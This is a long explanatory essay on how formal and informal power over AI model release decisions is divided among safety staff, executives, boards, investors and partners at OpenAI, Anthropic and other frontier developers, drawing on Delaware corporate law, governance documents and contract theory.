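# Safety staff, executives and investors: who holds power in AI companies, and why

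## Who holds power in an AI company, and what kinds of power are there?

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Like any large company, a frontier developer has owners, a board, a chief executive and staff, each with different legal rights. It also employs safety staff, whose main job is to study, test for or reduce the harm its AI systems could do. For example, they test whether a new model could help an amateur break into a water utility's network. They report their findings, but someone else usually decides how to respond.

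That division of labour made news in November 2026, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported staff worries at both companies, citing more than two dozen sources. According to the summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, insiders were arguing over whether to restrict future models to internal use, and even whether to continue training new ones. Some feared that executives would put profit first. Anthropic replied that it may hold back a release even when that is costly, and OpenAI that its new safety requirements could slow releases, but neither reply settles who would decide.

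### The five groups

Safety staff supply evidence and expert judgement. They want time and computing power to test a model before its release, and they want their results to be considered. They can lose their jobs, which would also end their access to the unreleased models they study.

Executives are the chief executive, the president and the heads of departments such as research and product. They set the company's direction and raise its money. They want better models than their rivals and paying customers, and many say they also want the technology to turn out well for humanity. If they make a bad decision, they can lose their jobs, or the company can fall behind its rivals.

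The board of directors supervises the executives. Some directors are executives themselves, and others come from outside the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Anthropic's lead independent director is Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Directors want the company to prosper, obey the law and keep to its stated purpose. They mostly risk losing their seats and their reputations.

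Investors supply money and want a return on it. Anthropic has raised about $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus the company published before selling shares to the public. It already spends tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly on chips and computing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Investors can lose what they put in, and some of them count a company's good intentions among the risks. Anthropic's legal duty to weigh the public good could lead some buyers to pay less for its shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

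A strategic partner invests in an AI developer and also sells to it, buys from it or distributes its models, as Microsoft does with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Partners bring computing power and customers. They have more at stake than an ordinary investor, because if the developer fails, they lose a buyer or supplier as well as their investment. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing, more than five times what it has raised.

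One person can fill several of these roles. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, a director and a large shareholder. A safety researcher with company stock is also, in a small way, an investor.

### How authority passes from shareholders to staff

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, like many large American companies, so Delaware law sets the basic rules for how they are governed.

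A share is a portion of a company's ownership and usually carries a vote. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders normally elect directors once a year, and each share counts for one vote unless the charter (the company's founding document) says otherwise. For example, a single share held by Anthropic's founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so members of the public can own much of the company without being able to outvote the founders on these matters. Such arrangements are called control rights, which are rights attached to shares or contracts that determine who may make which corporate decisions.

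Whatever votes shareholders hold, the authority to run the business lies with the board, according to the law textbook Open Casebook. Each board seat carries one vote. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and it may delegate its powers to committees of its own members. It also hires and fires the top executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide for lay readers. The chief executive runs the staff with authority that comes from the board. Section 141 mentions employees only once, as people whose reports directors may rely on.

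A fiduciary duty limits directors' power. It legally obliges them to act for someone else's benefit and not their own. In Delaware, this duty has two parts, loyalty (acting in good faith for the company and its stockholders) and care (making informed decisions). In an ordinary company, according to Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC* (2026), directors may consider other people's interests only so far as doing so advances the shareholders' financial interests.

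The law does not force a board to release every model that would make money. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess directors who decide with care, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if the decision later looks foolish. The rule clearly protects a board that delays a release because a disaster would ruin the company. Directors' duty to shareholders restricts them more when a company is for sale. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty.

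A public benefit corporation loosens this constraint. It is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm take this form. In July 2026, a Delaware court ruled for the first time on what this form requires of directors. Shareholders had sued over a financing deal that would raise two investors' holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report that the court dismissed the claims. It held that directors of such a company need not simply get shareholders the best price when control changes hands, and that the law protects them if their decision is informed, disinterested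 and not plainly irrational.

The public benefit corporation form lets a board put safety ahead of profit but puts little pressure on it to do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to help. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance competing interests, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL said was expected for Anthropic, 2% would be $30 billion. The listing in November 2026 therefore reduced the required holding to $2 million, which is perhaps within reach of a long-serving employee. That employee would still have to overcome the protection that defeated the shareholders in July.

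### A dangerous finding two weeks before release

All the rights described so far are formal power, meaning a right to decide, approve, veto, appoint or dismiss that is set out in law, a charter, a contract or company policy. Informal power is influence without such a right. It can come from expertise, reputation, being hard to replace or threatening to leave.

Suppose a developer with an ordinary Delaware charter plans to release a model on the 15th of the month. On the 1st, a safety researcher lets the model run for longer than the standard tests allow, and it breaks into a simulated hospital network without help. (The time pressure is realistic. Anthropic has warned investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.) The researcher thinks the release should wait two months. The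 formal positions are these:

| Who | What they may do about the release | Who may dismiss them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Advise | Managers, and ultimately the chief executive |
| Head of safety | Advise; block it only if company policy grants that right | Chief executive |
| Chief executive | Decide | Board |
| Board of directors | Overrule the chief executive | Shareholders with a majority of the votes |
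| Investors | Advise; replace directors if they have the votes | Nobody |
| Strategic partner | Advise; insist on whatever its contract grants | Nobody, though the contract may end |

The researcher reports to the head of safety, who takes the finding to the chief executive. The company may have a safety framework, which is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model shows them. If so, the finding may trigger extra safeguards, but someone has to decide whether it does. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that OpenAI's process is much like this invented example. An internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a person he designates decides, though a committee of the nonprofit's board can step in. Stokel-Walker found Anthropic's prospectus less clear about who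 has the final say.

If the chief executive listens, orders some extra filters and keeps the date, the board could reverse that decision in an afternoon, since Delaware directors may meet by conference call and a simple majority is normally enough. But the directors first have to hear of the finding, and the Delaware rules on boards give the researcher no right to tell them. If the chief executive sends them a reassuring summary, the law protects directors who rely on it in good faith, although *The Delaware Way* adds that the law expects them to read such material critically. A chief executive who controls what reaches the board therefore has more power than the table suggests.

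Shareholders act too slowly to matter here. They cannot order a delay, only replace the directors, and if they do that at a meeting, the company must fix the list of eligible voters at least ten days beforehand. A majority holder might replace the directors faster by written consent. The strategic partner may have no vote at all. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares that generally carry no vote and are held mainly by such partners. But if the invented company has promised the model to its partner's cloud customers by the 15th, the partner can point to the contract. It can also remind the chief executive that it supplies the computing power for the next model, though this is informal power, however large the partner is.

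The researcher has some of that power too. Suppose six senior engineers read the report and tell the chief executive they will resign if the model goes out on time. None of them has a right to stop the release, but the chief executive may well postpone it, because replacing them would take longer than two months. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that real companies fear this because staff who conclude that they work for the bad guys are hard to keep, and others like them are hard to hire. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes top researchers with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars who have openly opposed company strategy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. Employees also say they helped turn the company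 from resisting state regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources add that political backlash was pushing executives the same way, so it is hard to say how much of the change the researchers caused.

The scarce workers Curi describes are the people who make models more capable. Some safety researchers have those skills and could command the same terms, but a safety team that lacks them depends on support from the engineers who have them.

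Informal power also doesn't protect employees from formal power. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says, in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that their dismissal had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and that they had been warning colleagues about new model designs that would be harder to understand or control. Whichever account is right, the company had the power to dismiss them, and they had no comparable power over anyone above them.

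### Safety staff and people worried about safety

The chief executive in the invented case might be just as frightened of the model as the researcher, and real chief executives say they are frightened. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower improvement in the capabilities of AI models, though not for a halt to training. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed the same day and wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes both. They have much the same worry but hold different positions in the company. Hubinger belongs to the safety staff, while Amodei runs the company and shares with six co-founders the votes that outweigh all other shareholders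 on general matters.

Job titles are also a poor guide to how worried someone is. Some insiders in the November reports wanted training to stop, while others thought the problem could be fixed. People with formal responsibility for safety don't always come from the safety staff. KSL names the members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board as the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

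A founder who worries about AI's dangers may still make a different decision from a safety researcher. The researcher has only the danger to consider, while the chief executive has to weigh it against payroll, a rival's launch next week and the investors' patience, and may sincerely believe that falling behind a less careful company would be worse. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test of Anthropic's public purpose comes when pursuing it gets expensive.

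Safety staff plausibly have the least say over AI, given how Delaware law passes authority down. But the common complaint that the people most worried about AI have the least say over it is false as a general claim, because some of those people are chief executives. The questions to answer are why the rights to decide lie where they do, how often safety staff change a decision without having those rights, and whether a worried chief executive decides any differently from an unworried one in the two-week case.

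## Who controls the large AI developers?

The company in the two-week case had an ordinary Delaware charter, so its investors chose the board and the board chose the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic instead each let a body whose job is to protect the company's mission choose some or all of the directors. OpenAI's is a nonprofit that can also stop a release, a power that Anthropic's trust lacks. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have no such body, and founders or ordinary shareholders choose their boards.

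### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a commercial subsidiary, which the nonprofit's directors controlled. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. OpenAI needed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, not to object, because his office supervises charitable assets in the state. He gave that assurance in a memorandum of 28 clauses, most of them promises by OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025). OpenAI says the talks with his office and its Delaware counterpart took nearly a year.

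OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company through its Class N shares. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry almost no votes.) Under clause 2, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The nonprofit keeps this power until it chooses to give up the shares. Employees and investors own around 47% of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, but they don't appoint any directors.

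Clause 7 protects this control. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, rewrite its governance guidelines, issue more Class N shares or weaken the existing ones. It also needs approval to create other shares that carry a vote on directors, with an exception for one class of stock. An investor would therefore find it very hard to buy control, whatever it paid. But these rights don't cover everyday business decisions, such as when to train a model or what to charge for it, and they would not have applied in the two-week case.

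### What the California memorandum requires on safety

Clause 8 goes further than Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations because OpenAI's directors may not balance competing interests on safety and security. They must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests or "any other interest". Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, welcomed the clause and noted that it covers everything safety committee members do in that role.

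A director could rely on clause 8 to justify voting to hold back a profitable model, but the clause would probably not constrain a director who wanted to release it, because a mission to benefit all of humanity is broad enough to justify either vote. She might sincerely argue that a model that speeds up medical research should be released this month, or that OpenAI has to sell models to stay ahead of less careful rivals. The clause also applies to a question only after someone has classified it as a safety question.

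The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee is responsible for applying the mission to particular models. Clause 9 obliges the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. Under clause 11, the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the model's measured risks are low enough for release under OpenAI's own rules. This power would matter a great deal in the two-week case, because the hospital break-in came to light in a test that ran longer than the standard ones. The company's safety framework might not have caught it, but the committee could still stop the release.

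The committee's authority is less clear before a model is released. Clause 11 doesn't mention stopping a training run or the company's internal use of a model, although the committee's general remit, quoted in clause 9, covers both development and deployment. The insiders in the November reports were arguing about these earlier stages.

A veto is also of little use if the committee never hears of the problem. Clause 10 therefore gives the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees and to receive any safety information the board receives. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and representatives of the safety and security teams meet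 it regularly. Those meetings would help the researcher in the two-week case, who had no right to reach the board. But management presumably helps choose the representatives, and the memorandum gives no individual researcher the right to take a finding to Kolter.

Several of the other clauses could help the nonprofit form its own view. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior people must be available each quarter to meet the attorney general's office. Clause 13, which may be the most useful, gives the nonprofit free access to the company's staff, research and models where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. In principle, the committee could use this access to commission its own analysis of a worrying test.

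OpenAI made all these promises to the attorney general. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its right to appoint directors, and it must tell him in advance of any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum does not let him veto these changes, but he keeps his general powers over charities and can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone. An employee who thought the company was ignoring clause 8 could complain to the attorney general's office, but the memorandum would not give the employee a right to sue.

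Bonta predicted that "safety will be prioritized" under the new structure, according to The Fletcher School. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the restructuring a major loss for the public, but describes the committee's authority as a critical responsibility that the nonprofit managed to keep.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

Clause 21 requires anyone who sits on both OpenAI boards, as most of the nonprofit's directors do, to take yearly training on whose interests they serve. Transformer found that the two boards were virtually identical at the restructuring, with Kolter the one exception. If the nonprofit used its power to dismiss the company's board, its directors would therefore mostly be dismissing themselves. Transformer also described the nonprofit's directors as largely deferring to the chief executive, Sam Altman. In mid-2026 OpenAI listed eight nonprofit directors: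 Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Altman himself.

Because the two boards share directors, the nonprofit is a weaker check on decisions those directors have already made on the other board. The overlap does less harm when the chief executive has decided something alone, since seven of the eight directors are independent and can overrule him on either board.

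Clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to find a second director, besides Kolter, who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, appears to meet that requirement. OpenAI Foundation confirms that he sits on its board and the Safety and Security Committee, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. If nobody else has joined or left since mid-2026, two of the nonprofit's nine directors now have no vote on the company's board.

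When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. D'Angelo co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora, Nakasone is a retired general, and Seligman was Sony's general counsel. All four were still on the nonprofit's board in mid-2026, but only Kolter is certain to be on the committee today. If the other three are also still on it, the committee has five members, including Christiano.

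Christiano is a well-known alignment researcher who has also worked at the US government's centre for testing AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and stressed that these were subjective guesses. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. One of the field's most worried people now has a formal say in whether OpenAI may release a model, but he would have to persuade his colleagues on the committee to block a release.

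The nonprofit also has a reason to want OpenAI to earn money. OpenAI values the nonprofit's endowment at about $130 billion, according to The Fletcher School, and the endowment is essentially a stake in the company. A long halt could reduce the amount the nonprofit has to give away. Clause 8 forbids directors to consider this when they make decisions about safety, but they will still know the figure.

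### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026, at $83 each, according to the consumer-finance site Financer. Its prospectus describes five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
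| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few special matters | No |

Under this structure, the size of a shareholder's stake in Anthropic has little bearing on how much control the shareholder has. Amazon's Class N shares amount to 14.6% of the company's stock, according to Financer, but cannot elect directors. The founders' Class A shares come to roughly a tenth of the company, yet the founders win every general vote on which they agree. Each founder who stays has one vote inside Founder LLC, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority decides. While all seven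 remain, any four can therefore direct 50.1% of the vote.

The Class F share keeps that percentage however many new shares Anthropic issues. The votes also don't depend on the size of the founders' stakes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, so a founder could sell most of their stock and keep the same voting power. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives a practical reason for the arrangement. The seven founders split their stake evenly, so each has a modest holding, and without extra votes they would have had little influence once the public owned shares.

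### How Anthropic chooses its seven directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, which the company set up in 2023. Press accounts usually describe it as electing a majority of the board. That is correct as a description of the shares, but a closer account in Boston 25 News shows that the majority depends on the founders' consent:

- **Seats one to three:** the trust elects these directors and can remove them.
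- **Seats four to six:** the other shareholders elect these, which means the founders do if they vote together.
- **Seat seven:** the trust nominates this director, but nobody can take or lose the seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei was ignoring a serious danger, they could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit points out, because they can act only by choosing directors. They could replace their three directors with people who promise to vote him out, but that would make only three votes of seven. If the other shareholders' three directors backed him, the seventh director would decide. If the seventh also backed him, the trustees would need the nominating committee's consent to replace that director. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told Boston 25 News that the trust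 may not be able to remove a majority of the directors.

The trust's usefulness in a dispute therefore depends heavily on who holds the seventh board seat when the dispute begins. That director may be the most independent member of the board, since neither the trustees nor the founders, acting alone, appear able to remove him or her.

The founders have a say over that seat partly because of the trust's voting power. Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors. According to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), in The Standard, Anthropic used this exemption to give a committee seat to Daniela Amodei, who is its president and co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

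### The trustees and the terms of the trust

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* names three more trustees: Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined in October 2026. The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. The trust is supposed to include expertise in AI safety, but none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz calls it a good-governance body, not an AI safety body. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was a trustee in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. He has now served on the bodies that guard the mission at both companies.

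People with broad experience may be a reasonable choice for a body that mostly picks directors. That choice is harder to defend if the trustees must judge whether a chief executive is misreading a technical danger, because they would depend on the company's staff to explain the danger.

For years Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement, which sets out the trustees' powers and the rules for changing them. Critics worried that stockholders could rewrite it. The prospectus partly supports that worry. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, presumably through the employees' Class E shares. The number of those shares depends almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity. The trust is fairly secure if an override requires nearly all the employees, but if the founders need only a few colleagues who pledged a lot of stock,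 the trust keeps its powers only while the founders are content with it.

Class E gives Anthropic's safety staff a formal vote that their counterparts at other companies probably lack. But they share it with every other employee who has pledged stock, and its most important known use is to defeat the one body that exists to hold the company to its mission.

### The case for limiting the guardians

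Some experts worry more about oversight bodies that are too strong. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, gave Fortune (2026) the example of Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. The board later decided to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and American states responded by pulling almost $1 billion of pension money out of Unilever. Fried said that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted", however much they hurt the owner, and that nobody could easily remove them. He called the arrangement ill-considered and said he had assumed that no one would copy it. According to Fortune, OpenAI had the same design, and the same problem, before 2025.

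Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and designed their own company differently. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. The company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's directors answer to shareholders as well as to the mission, and the trust chooses only some of them. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim, though she thought a similar crisis was still possible.

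On this view the trust's limits are deliberate. A body that could remove the chief executive immediately might use the power badly, or use it well and then lose to investors and staff, as OpenAI's board did. A trust that can only change the board's membership has to act slowly and win over at least one director it didn't choose freely. The drawback is that some dangers may require a faster response. Gadinis notes that the trust cannot determine directors' everyday decisions, and deciding whether to go ahead with a release in two weeks is close to an everyday decision.

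A separate justification for the founders' extra votes is that they make a hostile takeover harder and protect costly safety decisions from shareholders who would have preferred the revenue. Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns buyers that the structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price, according to The Straits Times.

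However, shareholders do not always want less safety than founders. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which resisted activist shareholders' attempts over several years to raise policy issues, including children's safety, at annual meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety. Protection from shareholders helps safety when the people protected care more about it than the shareholders do. There is more reason to believe this of Anthropic's founders than of most, but they would have the same votes under the share if they changed their minds.

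### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

None of the other large developers has a separate body that chooses directors to serve a mission. InterCapital likens Anthropic's arrangement to the two classes of voting shares at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but the individuals who hold Alphabet's extra votes have no duty to use them for the public. Mark Zuckerberg has super-voting shares at Meta, according to The Next Web. ArcaMax reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is part of the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX's 2026 share offering concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times.

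| Developer | Parent company | Who can outvote everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together |
| Meta | None | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk |
| Microsoft | None | Nobody; ordinary shareholders have one vote per share |

Safety staff at the first three are in much the same position as those at Anthropic. They have to persuade a very small number of people, whom no shareholder vote can remove. At Microsoft, a majority of shareholders could replace the board over a safety issue, though only a very large scandal would bring so many of them together.

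### Are the people who control Anthropic worried enough?

Anthropic's safety staff may not need more formal power if the founders run the company and are worried about AI themselves. There is good evidence that they are worried. The founders left OpenAI together around the end of 2020 to build a company with more emphasis on safety. Before that, according to TIME, Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter, which commits it to developing powerful AI safely. Christopher Olah, another of the seven founders, is known for his work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. So at least one of the seven votes in Founder LLC belongs to someone who would count as safety staff at any developer. Anthropic also warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit.

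Critics can reply that the founders are also very large shareholders. Financial Express lists 241 million to 245 million Class A shares for each of them, counting some options and stock awards. At the offering price, each holding was worth about $20 billion. The founders sold less than 2% of their shares in the offering, and most of the rest are locked up until late 2027. If a delayed release lowered the share price by 10% before then, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper and could do little to avoid it.

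The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces the personal loss in that example to about $400 million. A loss of that size may not change the decision of someone who would still have several billion dollars. But the pledge doesn't make a founder indifferent to the share price. If he means to spend the money on causes he believes in, a higher price lets him do more of what he considers good, and he can want it without guilt.

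The money may matter less than the critics suppose, because a founder who owned no shares and was very worried about AI could still decide to hurry, believing that less careful companies would otherwise build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will not slow its models' progress unless the rest of the industry does too. Amodei had called for slower progress only weeks earlier. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and the company claims that it would lose to its rivals without this. A prospectus is weak evidence of what its signatories believe, since lawyers write it with buyers and lawsuits in mind, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is downplaying how much it would sacrifice for safety. Still, a company whose founders were much less worried would probably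 describe a similar plan.

The objection is right about who holds power at Anthropic, but its conclusion is less convincing. Worried founders are probably easier to persuade than unworried ones, and a researcher with an alarming test result would rather take it to Olah than to a stranger on a board. Still, if the founders hear the evidence and decide wrongly, nobody at Anthropic can overrule them within two weeks. OpenAI's committee could overrule Altman in that time, and its members may not consider revenue when they decide.

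The founders' worry will also stop influencing the company when they leave. Anthropic expects to outlast its founders, and the Class F share will end when most of them have gone. According to Reuters, the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so an outsider would need at least two elections to replace most of it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from that point, but he doubts this will happen before AI has transformed the world. The trust's safety expertise by then will depend on whom the trustees have chosen in the meantime.

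## Why does formal power follow the money?

OpenAI's investors cannot appoint its directors, and Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes. But both groups obtained other rights by contract when they supplied cash or computing power, whereas safety staff usually have only an employment contract.

Three features of AI financing explain much of this difference. No contract can cover every future event, so investors ask for the right to decide matters the contract leaves out. They also pay in instalments and can stop paying. Only a few companies can supply enough computing power to train a frontier model.

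### Who decides what a contract leaves out

Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre for one AI developer. With that developer as its customer, the building will earn $16 billion over its life. Their contract can't cover everything that might happen in ten years, such as a new kind of chip or a test result that makes the developer want to stop training. When something unforeseen happens, the two companies have to bargain again, and by then the cloud company has already spent its money. If the developer owns the building and neither side can earn anything from it without the other, they will probably split the $16 billion equally. The cloud company would then get $8 billion, which is less than it spent, so it won't build if it foresees this outcome.

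Now suppose the cloud company owns the building and could rent it to others for $9 billion. It won't accept less than that from the developer, so the two bargain only over the remaining $7 billion. If they split that evenly, the cloud company gets $12.5 billion in total, which is enough to make building worthwhile.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out this reasoning in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They treated ownership as holding residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves out. In their theory, the side whose investment matters more to the joint result should be the owner, because ownership protects that investment in later bargaining. By this reasoning, the founders should own the company if their work matters more than the investors' money.

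In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and John Moore applied the theory to employees. An owner can deny people access to what it owns, so employees who need a particular machine to do useful work have a reason to please its owner. A safety researcher similarly needs the unreleased model and the chips that run it. If she leaves, a rival may hire her, but she would then be testing the rival's models.

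The theory also suggests that employees seldom get control rights because they can take their skills with them when they leave, whereas the cloud company can't take back its $10 billion. The people a safety researcher wants to protect are mostly outside the company. A hospital that might suffer a cyberattack has invested nothing in the developer, so it takes no part when the developer and its investors negotiate control rights.

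In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton considered a founder who wants something besides money and an investor who wants only money. Under some conditions, the best contract lets the founder decide while the company does well and hands control to the investor when it does badly. Ordinary debt works like this, because the lender can seize assets only after the borrower misses a payment. Under such a contract, a chief executive could hold back a profitable model for safety's sake, but only while the company met its targets.

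Real contracts often follow this pattern. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied 213 venture capital investments in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003) and found that investors commonly gained votes and board seats if a company performed poorly, while founders kept or regained control as it did better.

Anthropic's founders are an example of the second outcome. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and public investors bought its shares even though the founders kept a majority of the general vote. Examples of investors taking control of a frontier developer after bad results are harder to find, because the largest developers have so far been able to keep raising money.

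Microsoft's contract with OpenAI shows how hard it is to write terms that depend on future events. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until a panel of experts verified that artificial general intelligence had arrived (Microsoft, 2025). There is no agreed test for that, so the companies had to settle in advance who would judge. In April 2026 they dropped this condition, and the payments now continue through 2030 however the technology develops (OpenAI, 2026).

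### Money that arrives in instalments

Funding a company in stages lets investors check its progress and stop if they are dissatisfied. In *Optimal Investment, Staging, and the Monitoring of Venture Capital* (1995), Paul Gompers found that venture capitalists checked more often on companies that did a lot of research and had few assets to sell if they failed.

The invented company in the two-week case might have an arrangement like this. It has $6 billion in cash and spends $12 billion a year more than it earns, so it loses $1 billion a month. An investor put in $10 billion last year and has promised another $12 billion at the end of this month, provided that the new model is on sale by then. The researcher wants a two-month delay. Counting from today, the company's money would last this long:

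| What happens | Cash available | Months until it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases on time and the investor pays | $18 billion | 18 |
| The company delays and the investor refuses to pay | $6 billion | 6 |
| The investor refuses and the company halves its losses | $6 billion | 12 |

Six months may be enough to find another investor, but anyone new will ask why the last one refused. Halving the losses would give the company more time, but would probably leave less computing power for the next model.

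Refusing is risky for the investor too, because if the company collapses, it loses the $10 billion it has already paid. It would probably rather waive the condition in return for something, such as cheaper shares. Suppose the discount costs the existing shareholders $3 billion. The chief executive then has to decide whether the researcher's finding justifies a two-month delay at that price. The investor has no right to set the release date and may never have heard of the hospital test, but its condition has made it more expensive to delay the release.

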